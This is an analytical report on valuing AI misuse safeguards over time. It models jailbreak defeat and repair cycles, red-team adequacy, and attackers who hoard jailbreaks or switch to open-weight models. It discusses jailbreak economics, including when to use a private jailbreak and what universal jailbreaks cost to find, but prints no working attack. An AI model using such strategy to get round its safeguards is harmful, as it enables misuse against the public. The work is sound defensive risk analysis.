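The equations describe safeguards of constant strength. To model a failure, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment many times. Novices begin attempts at random dates and progress at the speed the safeguards allow. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unsafeguarded assistant.

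In the example, the yearly rate of harm rises for some months after launch, as the first attempts finish, and then levels off. After the jailbreak it rises again towards a higher level, and would cross the threshold about three months later if the developer did nothing. The imaginary developer promises to respond within one month by improving the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the assistant, so the harm stays below the threshold.

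The delay exists because attempts take time. Suppose an attack needs 12 weeks of the model's help and one novice starts each week. A novice who starts on the day the jailbreak appears needs until week 12 to finish, so a repair in week 4 stops everyone who started since the jailbreak when they are at most a third of the way through. Some who were nearly finished when the jailbreak appeared will still succeed. But if the attack needs only two days of help, nearly all the novices who start in those four weeks will finish before the repair, so it will protect only against later attempts.

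Clymer and colleagues say that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such harms as an open question because a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards fast enough. They also expect that a safety case like theirs would be hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. Against such harms, a safeguard gets credit only for the time before anyone finds a jailbreak.

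Much computer crime is of this fast kind, including the August attack on print-management software. The assumption that an attacker benefits from only a few answers a day also fits someone working in a laboratory much better than someone running hundreds of agents. The response-time argument is therefore most convincing for biological weapons and weakest for hacking, which Anthropic calls particularly challenging for AI safeguards.

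Even for slow harms, the three-month figure comes from example settings. A developer whose usual risk is just below the threshold would cross it much sooner than one whose risk is far below it. The promised month also starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. In the example, that leaves two months to notice the jailbreak, which is plenty if it is on a public forum but may not be enough if a small group keeps it private. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to search forums and buy jailbreaks on black markets throughout the deployment, which would catch those that are for sale.

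The paper's outline of the simulation code also mistakenly counts an attacker's earlier progress twice when a jailbreak arrives. A novice with a 5 per cent chance of success the day before would jump to about 10 per cent. If the program behind the published chart has the same error, the chart exaggerates how fast the harm rises, and the true delay in the example is longer than three months. The outline also measures the length of each attempt from the start of the simulation instead of the start of the attempt, so the three months are at best a rough illustration.

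### More attempts, and attempts that are connected

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

They assume the same number of attempts a year whether or not an AI assistant exists. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, lets the number vary. He models an individual or very small group engineering a virus that causes an epidemic. In his scenario, future AI systems coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no further safeguards. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. He also doubles the share of capable people who try in a given year, but leaves it unchanged for biologists with laboratory doctorates, whose share was already the highest. His central estimate of the yearly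 chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent (range 0.15 to 13 per cent).

Nobody has good data on how many people would try because an AI model had made it look possible. Righetti's doubling is a judgement, but it makes a big difference in the worked case. If the assistant's existence doubles attempts from ten to twenty, the expected harm with a four-week safeguard rises from £8 million to £16 million, and the uplift from £5.7 million to £13.7 million. Setting a to twenty throughout would understate the uplift, because it also doubles the harm that would have happened without AI. A developer using a single number would have to set it at about 24 to get the right uplift, although nobody expects 24 attempts. It is simpler to use a different number of attempts for each scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025)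 already estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes, which makes this easy.

Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent. If attempts tended to succeed or fail together, the average harm would stay the same but be concentrated in a few very bad years. The larger problem is that attackers teach one another, which shortens the evasion time. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, mentions research at Cambridge that found cells of the armed group Boko Haram training each other in jailbreaking. This is a second-hand account of one group, but a jailbreak found by one cell could clearly save the others from having to find their own.

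In the simulation, publishing a jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when. In reality, publicity could attract newcomers. The AI Security Institute, which employs three of the paper's authors, says in its summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will increase during deployment, though not all of them will be planning an attack. For slow harms, a surge makes little difference in the first month because newcomers also need time. By the third month, they may be causing much of the extra harm. If attempts tripled, the new level in the worked case would be £34.8 million a year instead of £11.6 million. For fast harms, the surge would matter from the first day.

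### Whether the red team is good enough

The risk model is conservative only if the testers are at least as good at evasion as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues hire contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, replace the weakest and give none of the contractors shares in the developer. The testers also get any resources a novice could get, including money, other AI models and published jailbreaks.

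These precautions are sensible, and individual testers probably would beat individual novices. But novices can use jailbreaks that other people have published, so it is fairer to compare the red team with the most skilled members of the public. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting testers use anything they find online. This measures the effect of a published jailbreak soon after it appears, but a test before launch cannot include jailbreaks that are still unpublished.

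Even the assumption that novices are slow may be wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that safeguards did not meaningfully impede novices working on computer-based biology tasks with both good and bad uses, and that access to AI models often raised their performance to expert level or above. Developers may deliberately allow many such questions, so the result does not show that novices can obtain the most dangerous answers. But it suggests that a developer should test real novices before assuming that they need many times as long as an expert.

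The same study found that refusing outright was often less effective than giving plausible but wrong or misleading information. The standard version of Clymer and colleagues' test gives too little credit to any safeguard that works by misleading people. Graders tell testers how good each answer is, so testers lose only a few minutes on a wrong submission, while an attacker who acts on a wrong answer could lose weeks. Clymer and colleagues also describe a stricter version with heavy penalties for wrong submissions, which would be more realistic but needs testers who don't already know the answers. Developers would also have to consider the honest researchers that such a safeguard would mislead.

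### How much confidence the numbers can bear

Murray and colleagues cite the paper among early attempts to put numbers into safety cases, and they raise a problem for all of them. Confidence in an overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it, and simple ways of combining claims often assume that they are independent. The argument by Clymer and colleagues rests on about ten separate claims, such as that the requests are representative and that the developer will respond in time. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. The overall conclusion might still hold if one claim were false, particularly if the others were cautious, but the developer could no longer use the argument to prove it.

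Murray and colleagues address this by giving each quantity a range, sampling from the ranges many times and reporting the spread of results. They admit there is too little data on actual harm from AI to check such models properly. The evasion curve has a similar gap, since few shared metrics exist for assessing how safeguards perform in the real world over time, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

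*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Roel Dobbe. He argues that multiplying probabilities may be wrong for AI because the method was built for components that fail at random, whereas AI failures come from complex interactions between people and technology. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats *a* as a fixed constant. It is less damaging to the idea that evasion uses up an attacker's time, because that is a claim about people. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and in a comment quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by researchers. Timm and colleagues were more cautious still, setting only a minimum standard and writing that a full safety case would need deep risk modelling.

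An assessor who uses the model for a gross-disproportion calculation also has to reverse some of its cautious assumptions. Suppose experts need seven hours to defeat a safeguard and novices need four weeks. Treating the novices as experts is cautious in a safety case, because it overstates the remaining risk. But in the worked case, it also cuts the harm that the safeguard appears to prevent from £3.6 million a year to about £175,000. A developer could then reject a safeguard costing £2 million a year because it seemed to cost more than eleven times its benefit, even though it would prevent more harm than it cost.

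## Calculating the harm averted over a safeguard's working life

The last example valued a safeguard that takes novices four weeks to defeat at £3.6 million a year. That figure holds only while the safeguard stays as strong as it was when the red team tested it. A developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs the total for all the years of service. An assessor can get it by multiplying the harm expected in each year by the share of it that the safeguard will prevent in that year, and adding the results:

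credit = (harm in year 1 × share prevented in year 1) + (harm in year 2 × share prevented in year 2) + …

If the yearly harm expected without the safeguard, H, or the share of it prevented, s, changes within a year, the assessor can work in months or use an integral, credit = ∫ H(t) s(t) dt. HSE's multiplication for the chemical plant is the special case in which H and s are constant.

In this invented example, misuse of a hosted model would cause £20 million of harm a year without a safeguard, counting only uplift, and the developer will offer the model for three years. While the safeguard is intact, it prevents 90 per cent of that harm, or £18 million a year (£1.5 million a month). If it stayed intact for all three years, it would avert £54 million. The figures below leave out discounting because, at HSE's rate of 1.5 per cent, it would reduce this total by a little over £1 million.

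### Protection that halves every six months

Suppose the developer never repairs the safeguard, and the share of harm it prevents halves every six months, from 90 per cent at release to 45 per cent after half a year and 22.5 per cent after a year. With a half-life of h years and a starting share of s₀, the share prevented after t years is s₀ × (1/2)^(t/h). Adding that up over Y years of service gives

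credit = H × s₀ × (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − (1/2)^(Y/h))

The term h ÷ ln 2 is the length of full protection that would do as much good as the whole decaying curve. For a six-month half-life it is 0.721 years, or less than nine months. The last term removes the part of the curve that falls after the model retires, here one sixty-fourth. In the example:

£20m × 0.9 × 0.721 × 0.984 = £12.8m

About half of that, £6.5 million, comes in the first six months, and £0.2 million comes in the last six. Assuming constant protection would give the safeguard more than four times the credit it deserves, and the error grows the longer the safeguard is in service. Over ten years, constant protection would avert £180 million, while the decaying safeguard would avert £13 million.

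A half-life can describe a safeguard that weakens gradually as more attackers learn a method that works, or one that works fully until it fails for everyone, with an even chance of failing in any six months. The average harm averted is £12.8 million in both cases, but the results vary much more when failure is sudden. Half the time the safeguard would fail within six months and avert less than £9 million, and one time in 64 it would last the full three years and avert £54 million. Refusal training on an open-weight model is closer to the sudden case.

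### Protection that attackers break and developers restore

A hosted model's safeguard goes through cycles. It works until someone defeats it, stays defeated until a repair takes effect, and then works again. If the time to defeat averages F and the time to repair averages R, a cycle lasts F + R and the safeguard is intact for F of it:

share of time intact = F ÷ (F + R)

R is the whole period of exposure, including the days before the developer notices the jailbreak. Defeats will come at irregular intervals, but the long-run share depends only on the averages.

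In the example, attackers defeat the safeguard after four months and the developer takes half a month to repair it. The safeguard is therefore intact for 4 of every 4.5 months, or 32 of the 36 months. At £1.5 million a month, it averts £48 million of harm. Without any repairs, it would have averted £6 million, all in the first four months.

This calculation assumes that misuse continues at the same rate whether or not the safeguard is working. But a published jailbreak attracts people, including some who had tried before and given up. Suppose misuse triples while the safeguard is down. Harm then runs at £5 million a month, or £20 million over the four months of exposure. In the 32 months when the safeguard works, the 10 per cent of harm that it fails to stop comes to £5.3 million. The total is £25.3 million, compared with £60 million without the safeguard, so the safeguard averts £34.7 million.

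The time to repair matters much more when misuse surges:

| Time to repair | Share of time intact | Harm averted if misuse is steady | Harm averted if misuse triples during exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.2% | £53.6m | £52.6m |
| A quarter of a month | 94.1% | £50.8m | £43.8m |
| Half a month | 88.9% | £48.0m | £34.7m |
| 1 month | 80.0% | £43.2m | £19.2m |
| 2 months | 66.7% | £36.0m | −£4.0m |

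Cutting the repair time from one month to half a month averts another £4.8 million of harm if misuse is steady and another £15.5 million if it triples.

The negative figure would mean that the safeguard did more harm than good, and an assessor should doubt it. If the surge consists of attackers who had been waiting, they can cause no more harm than the safeguard had postponed, so the credit cannot be negative. A negative credit is possible only if news of the jailbreak attracted people who would never have misused an unprotected model. That may happen for a few days after a well-publicised jailbreak, but it probably doesn't last two months. The right-hand column is therefore more believable for short repairs than for long ones.

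The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so doubling the time to defeat has the same effect as halving the time to repair. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a race between a developer's testers and an attacker to find the same weakness. The expected time for which the attacker can use the weakness is the chance that the attacker finds it first, divided by the developer's repair rate. Faster repair therefore shortens the exposure without making it less likely, a distinction the ratio leaves out.

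In the example, a developer could cut the total exposure from four months to two either by having its own testers close four of the eight weaknesses before anyone used them or by repairing all eight twice as fast. Either approach would avert about £51 million, but faster repairs would still leave eight defeats, compared with four under better testing. This difference hardly matters for fraud. If a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, the number of defeats matters more than how long each one lasts, so the formula understates the harm from short exposures. For harms that need months of the model's help, it overstates that harm.

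### Whether each repair delays the next defeat

The calculation uses the same time to defeat in every cycle. That time would lengthen if repairs used up the supply of jailbreaks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a developer will eventually close every weakness if four conditions hold: the set of possible attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each remaining one, every repair works, and no later update undoes it.

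How soon this happens depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose testers try one of 1,000 possible attacks at random each time. If each repair closes only the attack that prompted it, the testers need about 7,500 tries on average to close them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, they need about 29.

Even the better case depends on a fixed set of attacks. When a developer lets its model read longer documents or use new tools, attackers gain new options. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set keeps growing, a developer can eventually block each attack and still be vulnerable to another at every moment.

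The assumption that updates preserve earlier repairs is also doubtful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness sometimes rose and sometimes fell between versions, and that the changes differed across types of harm. An automated attacker found the failures in days without help from a human expert.

In the example, if attackers took a tenth longer to defeat the safeguard each time than the time before, it would avert £49.5 million instead of £48 million. If they took a tenth less time, it would avert £44.8 million. If the times stayed the same but each repair restored two percentage points less protection than the last (90 per cent, then 88, then 86), it would avert £44.3 million. Each of these changes has less effect than the surge in misuse.

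### How engineers average the failures of a safety device

Engineers have a standard method for equipment that fails unnoticed. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stand open for years, and nobody knows that it has stuck until somebody tests it or an emergency requires it to close. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* calculates the average chance that such a device will fail when needed as

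average chance of failure = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is close to zero. It rises steadily until the next test, so its average is half its final value. In HSE's example, a valve with a failure rate of 0.016 a year, tested every four years, has an average chance of 0.032 of having failed.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that the result is also the share of time the device is out of action, so it corresponds to the defeated share of the cycle. If attackers take four months to defeat the safeguard, and the developer checks it once a month and repairs it immediately, the formula gives 0.25 × 1 ÷ 2, or 12.5 per cent. The cycle calculation gives 11.1 per cent, because a monthly check leaves an average exposure of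 about half a month in a cycle of about four and a half months.

The two agree only when failures are rare between checks. With a yearly check, the inspection formula would put the safeguard out of action for 150 per cent of the time. (The exact answer, for defeats at random times, is about 68 per cent.)

HSE adds a quick partial test of the same valve every three months, which detects failures that account for 0.009 of the valve's yearly failure rate of 0.016. This lowers the average chance of failure from 0.032 to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 0.014, because the faults it cannot detect would still go unnoticed until the full test, which is done every four years. Similarly, a developer that checks its classifier every night against all the jailbreaks it has collected is running a partial test. More frequent checks will catch repairs that have stopped working,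 but they will not find a new technique.

Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the time when a device has failed without anyone knowing from the time when engineers are repairing it. An undersea oil-well valve that is tested every six months and takes a month to repair has a hidden failure about 1.8 per cent of the time and is under repair for about another 0.6 per cent. If the operator stops production during the repair, the repair adds no exposure. Anthropic likewise ended the exposure of Fable 5 by switching the model off. With a pair of valves, keeping the working one in service while repairing the other reduces the unprotected time during repairs by a factor of at least 40. An AI developer can similarly keep its other safeguards running, and tighten them, while it retrains the one that failed.

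But the inspection formula was made for devices that face an emergency less than once a year. HSE's rule of thumb is that the rate of emergencies multiplied by the time between tests should be far below one, so that an inspector finds a fault before an emergency happens. People try to misuse a popular AI model every day, so an attacker will nearly always find the fault before an inspector does.

The averaging also assumes that emergencies are no more likely when the device has failed than when it is working. That is reasonable for a storage tank, because a stuck valve does not cause the tank to start overfilling, but attackers seek out failures. In the example, averaging over time gives a total harm of £12 million, less than half the £25.3 million that results if misuse triples during exposure.

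Ordinary safety calculations often leave out attackers. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) finds that layer of protection analysis, a common method that multiplies together the failure chances of successive protections, sets the chance of a security failure to zero. When the paper adds attacks to the equations, engineers have to consider a safety system's security when choosing it.

The averages are even worse when attackers know the developer's schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a game in which an attacker and a defender take turns seizing control of a computer system, and neither knows who holds it until they move. If the attacker moves every four months and the defender every month, both from random starting points, the attacker takes control in a quarter of the defender's intervals and keeps it for half of each one on average. The attacker therefore has control 12.5 per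 cent of the time, the same figure the inspection formula gives.

An attacker who learns when the defender last moved can move straight afterwards and hold control most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender who moves at random intervals removes this advantage. The game probably exaggerates the danger for AI safeguards, because its attacker can always take control by giving up points, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak may not find one. But if a developer updates its classifier on the first of every month, anyone with an unused jailbreak can wait until just after an update to start using it.

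Treating a safeguard as either intact or defeated can also overstate the loss. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a book chapter on safety software, argues that an average based on time out of action is meant mainly for hardware. A software error appears only when the program receives an input that triggers it, so the chance of failure applies to each use, not to a period of time. A jailbreak resembles both kinds of failure. The safeguard still blocks ordinary harmful requests but fails for people who know the method. If only half of the example's misuse comes from people who learn of each jailbreak, and misuse does not surge, the eight defeats cost £3 million instead of £6 million.

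A private jailbreak is the AI equivalent of a hidden failure. If a group responsible for a tenth of the harm finds one in month six and the developer never notices, that group's misuse over the remaining 30 months would reduce the credit by about £4 million. That is two thirds of the reduction from all eight public defeats combined, even though everyone can use those.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

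Some of the example's inputs are much better supported by evidence than others. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. The baseline is the £48 million of harm that the repaired safeguard averts when misuse is steady.

| Input | Value used | Basis | Alternative | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm without a safeguard | £20m | Guess | A third as much, or three times as much | £16m or £144m |
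| Share prevented while intact | 90% | Tests of blocked requests | 60% | £32m |
| Time to defeat | 4 months | Expert hours in tests | 1 month or 12 months | £36m or £51.8m |
| Time to repair | Half a month | One public case | 2 months | £36m |
| Misuse during exposure | No change | Guess | Triples | £34.7m |

The yearly harm matters most because the credit is proportional to it, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Righetti's range for a single kind of attack was much wider than a factor of three in either direction, so the alternatives in the table may cover too narrow a range.

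The formula needs the share of harm prevented. This term has the most evidence, but researchers count blocked requests or failed attacks, which is a slightly different measure. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 resisted 89 per cent of attacks of the type it handled worst. This is not reassuring, according to the study, because successful attacks usually took only one or two steps and millions of people use these models every day. Most of the tests would count an attacker who fails at first and then gets through as a success for the safeguard, but the formula would count that as a failure.

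Researchers have good measurements of the time to defeat, but not in months in service, the unit the formula uses. AISI and the talk *State of Jailbreaks* give hours of expert work, and Timm and colleagues give dollars. To convert the hours to months, a developer has to know how much effort the public puts into looking for jailbreaks. If a jailbreak takes seven expert hours to find and the public's efforts equal seven expert hours a month, someone will find one about once a month, and the safeguard in the example averts £36 million. For the time to defeat to be four months, the public's efforts would have to equal less than two expert hours a month, which is hard to believe of a popular model. But if finding a jailbreak takes 3,000 hours, as Anthropic's first bounty suggests it might, four months corresponds to 750 hours a month. Developers could narrow this range by publishing the date of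 each confirmed defeat, even without describing the jailbreak.

A repair time of half a month is close to the 19 days for which Fable 5 was withdrawn, but that withdrawal is a poor guide to ordinary repairs. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse rises after a jailbreak becomes public, although a developer could check its own logs for this.

If a duty-holder claims that a measure costs too much, HSE expects them to vary the inputs and show that the conclusion still holds. For AI safeguards, changing one input at a time is not enough, because the same cause can worsen several inputs. When a jailbreak spreads through forums, more people may try it and the next variant may come sooner. With a time to defeat of one month and a repair time of two months, the safeguard is intact for a third of the time and averts £18 million of harm, assuming no surge in misuse.

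### When the yearly harm changes

More capable models could raise the yearly harm because they can help attackers do worse things and because they lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured the second effect on several Claude models, using five benchmarks. Scores fell less for more capable models under almost every jailbreak tested. Some common jailbreaks lowered the small Haiku 4.5's scores considerably but reduced those of Sonnet 4 and later models by less than 10 per cent. More elaborate jailbreaks still lowered the weaker models' scores a lot, and this loss shrank more gradually as capability increased.

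A defeated safeguard on an older model therefore still gave some protection, because the jailbroken model was worse at its job. If a jailbreak made the model in the example 30 per cent less useful to attackers, the safeguard would avert about £2 million more harm during the four months of exposure. With the most capable models, this remaining protection has almost disappeared. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to how useful a model is to a criminal, but it is fairly clear that the protection shrinks as models become more capable.

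The effect of more harmful answers is much larger. The table compares steady harm with harm that doubles each year (£20 million, £40 million, £80 million) and harm that halves (£20 million, £10 million, £5 million). Misuse does not surge in any of the cases.

| Yearly harm without a safeguard | Constant protection | Defeated every 4 months, repaired in half a month | Six-month half-life, no repair |
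|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | £54m | £48m | £12.8m |
| Doubles each year | £126m | £112m | £17.0m |
| Halves each year | £31.5m | £28m | £11.1m |

When harm doubles each year, the repaired safeguard still averts 80 per cent of it, while the unrepaired one averts 12 per cent, down from 21 per cent when harm is steady, because it is weakest in the year when the harm is greatest. A developer that expects its next models to be more dangerous and plans to keep the same safeguard on them therefore has more to gain from repairs in the third year than in the first.

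The yearly harm could also fall as open-weight models improve. A safeguard that never weakened would then avert £22.5 million less than if the harm stayed steady. The decaying safeguard would avert only £1.7 million less, because three quarters of the harm it averts is in the first year, before the yearly harm has begun to fall.

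## Attackers who wait or switch targets, and what security economics advises

So far, the calculations have assumed that attackers use whatever works as soon as they find it. Some will instead save a jailbreak for later, and others will switch to a different model. Both behaviours change how much harm a safeguard averts and can make it look stronger than it is. Security economists have worked out how much a firm should spend on defences and whether it should wait to see where attackers strike, but they assumed the firm could survive a mistake.

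### When to use a jailbreak

Someone who finds a strong jailbreak may do better to keep it for a later model. A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, describes this choice with a short mathematical model. Using a jailbreak helps the developer discover and patch it. Keeping it is also risky, because the developer may improve its classifiers, someone else may report the same method, or the method may fail on the next model. But the next model will be more capable, so a jailbreak that still works on it will be worth more.

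In the essay's model, the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value grows by one unit each time the capability of AI models doubles, which takes τ months. A jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months is the chance that the jailbreak still works multiplied by what it is worth by then:

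U(Δ) = (1/2)^(Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h ÷ ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

The essay sets τ at about 4.3 months. According to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that is how long it takes for the length of task the models can complete to double. For a jailbreak with a half-life of a year, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or 13 months. If the half-life is under about three months, an attacker gains nothing by waiting.

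| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to use it | Chance it still works then | Expected value (use today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Today | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | Today | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | After 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | After 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | After 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

The exact date of the attack matters less than the formula suggests. With a half-life of a year, an attacker who acts between six months and two years from now gets at least 1.6 times the value of acting today. The model therefore predicts whether attackers will wait better than it predicts when they will act.

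The result depends heavily on how a jailbreak's value grows, and the author acknowledges that straight-line growth may be wrong in either direction. If the value doubled each time capability did, an attacker would never have a reason to stop holding a jailbreak with a half-life longer than 4.3 months. If the value stopped growing after two doublings of capability, nobody would wait longer than 8.6 months. Impatience also shortens the wait. An attacker who values money half as much for each year it is delayed would treat a one-year half-life as six months, and would wait 4.4 months instead of 13.

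Nobody has measured the half-life of a private jailbreak. RAND estimated that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but a software product can stay in use for a decade, while AI developers replace their models far more often. A half-life of several months seems more plausible than one of several years, at least for jailbreaks that depend on the quirks of one model.

The model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak once, at a time of their choosing. If they could use it for months without anyone noticing, they would have no reason to wait, because they could profit from it now and again later. Hoarding therefore makes most sense against a developer whose monitoring would soon catch the jailbreak in use.

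### What a quiet period proves

A developer that has seen few jailbreaks since release may have a strong safeguard, but it sees only the jailbreaks that people are willing to reveal, and the model implies that the best ones are the most worth keeping secret. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software exploits, but it offers no direct evidence.

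Other attackers may not have started looking for jailbreaks. People with the skills to build strong ones, such as experienced hackers, may find today's models too weak to be worth the effort, and would take an interest once a model could do something they cannot. An estimate of time to defeat based on public jailbreaks of one model could then be far too long for the next model, even if its safeguard were just as good.

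This problem affects bounties more than tests by paid experts, since a red team has no reason to hide what it finds. An attacker who holds a jailbreak with a half-life of a year expects to gain 1.9 times its present value by waiting, so a reward equal to its present value is only about half what the attacker would want. A reward is more likely to attract people who would never have misused the jailbreak.

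A developer can discourage hoarding by shortening the half-life of jailbreaks. Its testers can find and close jailbreaks that nobody has used yet, and it can retrain its classifiers on whole families of techniques instead of single prompts. Cutting the half-life from twelve months to three would reduce an attacker's expected gain from 1.9 to 1.0, but it would bring the attack forward by about a year. Attackers who had been saving jailbreaks would use them before they stopped working, so the developer might see more misuse just after improving its defences. An assessor who counted incidents over the following few months could conclude that the improvement had failed.

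Repairing a jailbreak quickly after somebody uses it, by contrast, reduces the harm from each attack but gives no one a reason to attack sooner, unless the same repair also closes jailbreaks that others are holding. Suppose faster repair halves what an attacker can gain, no matter when they strike. Every figure in the table's last column then halves, and the best date to attack stays the same.

### Switching to a less protected model

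An attacker who only needs a capable model will use one whose safeguards are easier to defeat. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, for example, finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 on average for one leading model and would have cost more than $14,200 for another.

Criminals have long behaved this way. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) describe how card fraud moved after UK banks began to ask for a PIN instead of a signature. Fraud in shops declined, but criminals began using cloned British cards to withdraw money at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and to buy things online and by phone, where nobody checked the card. The banks had correctly predicted the savings on lost and stolen cards, but not how quickly the fraud would move. People who run networks of hijacked computers similarly concentrate on the most careless internet providers and leave only when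 a provider cleans up or shuts down.

A safeguard's value therefore depends on what attackers can do with their second choice. Suppose that misuse of one unprotected model would cause £10 million of harm a year, and that the same people could cause £7 million with the best alternative. A perfect safeguard on the first model would prevent £3 million of harm. If the alternative were just as capable, the safeguard would prevent none, although the developer would see misuse of its own product stop.

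The credit is then hard to divide between companies. Take two equally capable models, and attackers who would cause £10 million of harm with whichever is easier to misuse:

| Models with a perfect safeguard | Harm a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | £10m |
| One | £10m |
| Both | £0 |

The first developer to protect its model gets no credit, and the second gets all £10 million. If each assumes the other will act, both can claim the full £10 million, which counts the same harm twice. If each assumes the other will do nothing, neither has a reason to act. An assessor therefore has to state what they assume about other developers. A sensible approach is to base one calculation on what the others do now and a second on what they have credibly promised to do.

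Switching is rarely as complete as in this example. Attackers have accounts, tools and habits tied to one model, and many know little about the others. But someone who has spent weeks planning an attack can probably spend an afternoon comparing models.

### When an open-weight model catches up

The most convenient alternative for a determined attacker is an open-weight model. These models have usually been less capable than the best hosted ones. A safeguard on a hosted model prevents harm for longer when open-weight models are further behind.

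According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in late September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Claude Mythos. In Anthropic's own test of building complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser, Mythos succeeded 56 times in 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a second test, on taking full control of a program, Mythos succeeded 6 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3 4 per cent. Two other well-known open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

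Anthropic sells hosted models and has called for regulation, so it benefits if people worry about open models, but the government centre's similar finding makes the result more credible. The result came about three and a half months after Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. Anthropic had built a Mythos model before that, so the lag behind the best hosted model was somewhat longer, perhaps half a year. That is one estimate for one skill, and it depends heavily on which open model an assessor picks, as the failures of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash show. Assessors should pick the best open model because attackers will.

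The safeguard in the previous section would avert £54 million over three years if it never weakened, but its credit would fall to £9 million if an unprotected equivalent appeared after six months. The table shows how the date the equivalent appears affects the credit for that safeguard and two weaker ones, assuming that each prevents nothing from then on.

| Unprotected equivalent appears | Constant protection | Defeated every 4 months, repaired in half a month | Six-month half-life, no repair |
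|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | £4.5m | £4.5m | £3.8m |
| After 6 months | £9.0m | £8.3m | £6.5m |
| After 12 months | £18.0m | £16.5m | £9.7m |
| Never | £54.0m | £48.0m | £12.8m |

Repairs lose most of their value when an equivalent comes early. The repaired safeguard averts £35 million more than the unrepaired one if no equivalent appears, but less than £2 million more if one appears after six months. In that case, nearly all of the credit depends on how strong the safeguard is when the model is released. A developer that regularly releases more capable models starts a new period of credit with each one, so it has more reason to strengthen safeguards before each launch than to keep repairing those on its old models.

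The fall to zero is too abrupt, however. Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed, so most people would have to rent it. Many fraudsters could not set up such a model or would not bother. But Anthropic found that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash could build a working chain of exploits for known flaws for $20.40. After Anthropic removed the full model's refusal training, it refused only 6 per cent of requests in Anthropic's tests. A model that is equivalent for hacking may also not be equivalent for biology, so an assessor needs a separate date for each kind of harm.

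Open-weight models also weaken the case for hoarding jailbreaks. In the waiting model, a jailbreak gains value because hosted models improve, but open models improve too. If open models stay one doubling (4.3 months) behind, a jailbroken hosted model is worth one unit more than an open one no matter how long the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works keeps falling, so the best time to use it is today. Hoarding makes sense only if hosted models are pulling further ahead, or if each extra unit of capability is worth more than the last.

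### A severity scale with a moving baseline

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published when it restored Fable 5, makes the same comparison with what attackers could do anyway. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

The rating adds up scores for discoverability, ease of weaponization, breadth (how many different hacking tasks the jailbreak works on), and capability gain (how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have). A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers along with a few right ones scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to tell them apart. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or public it is.

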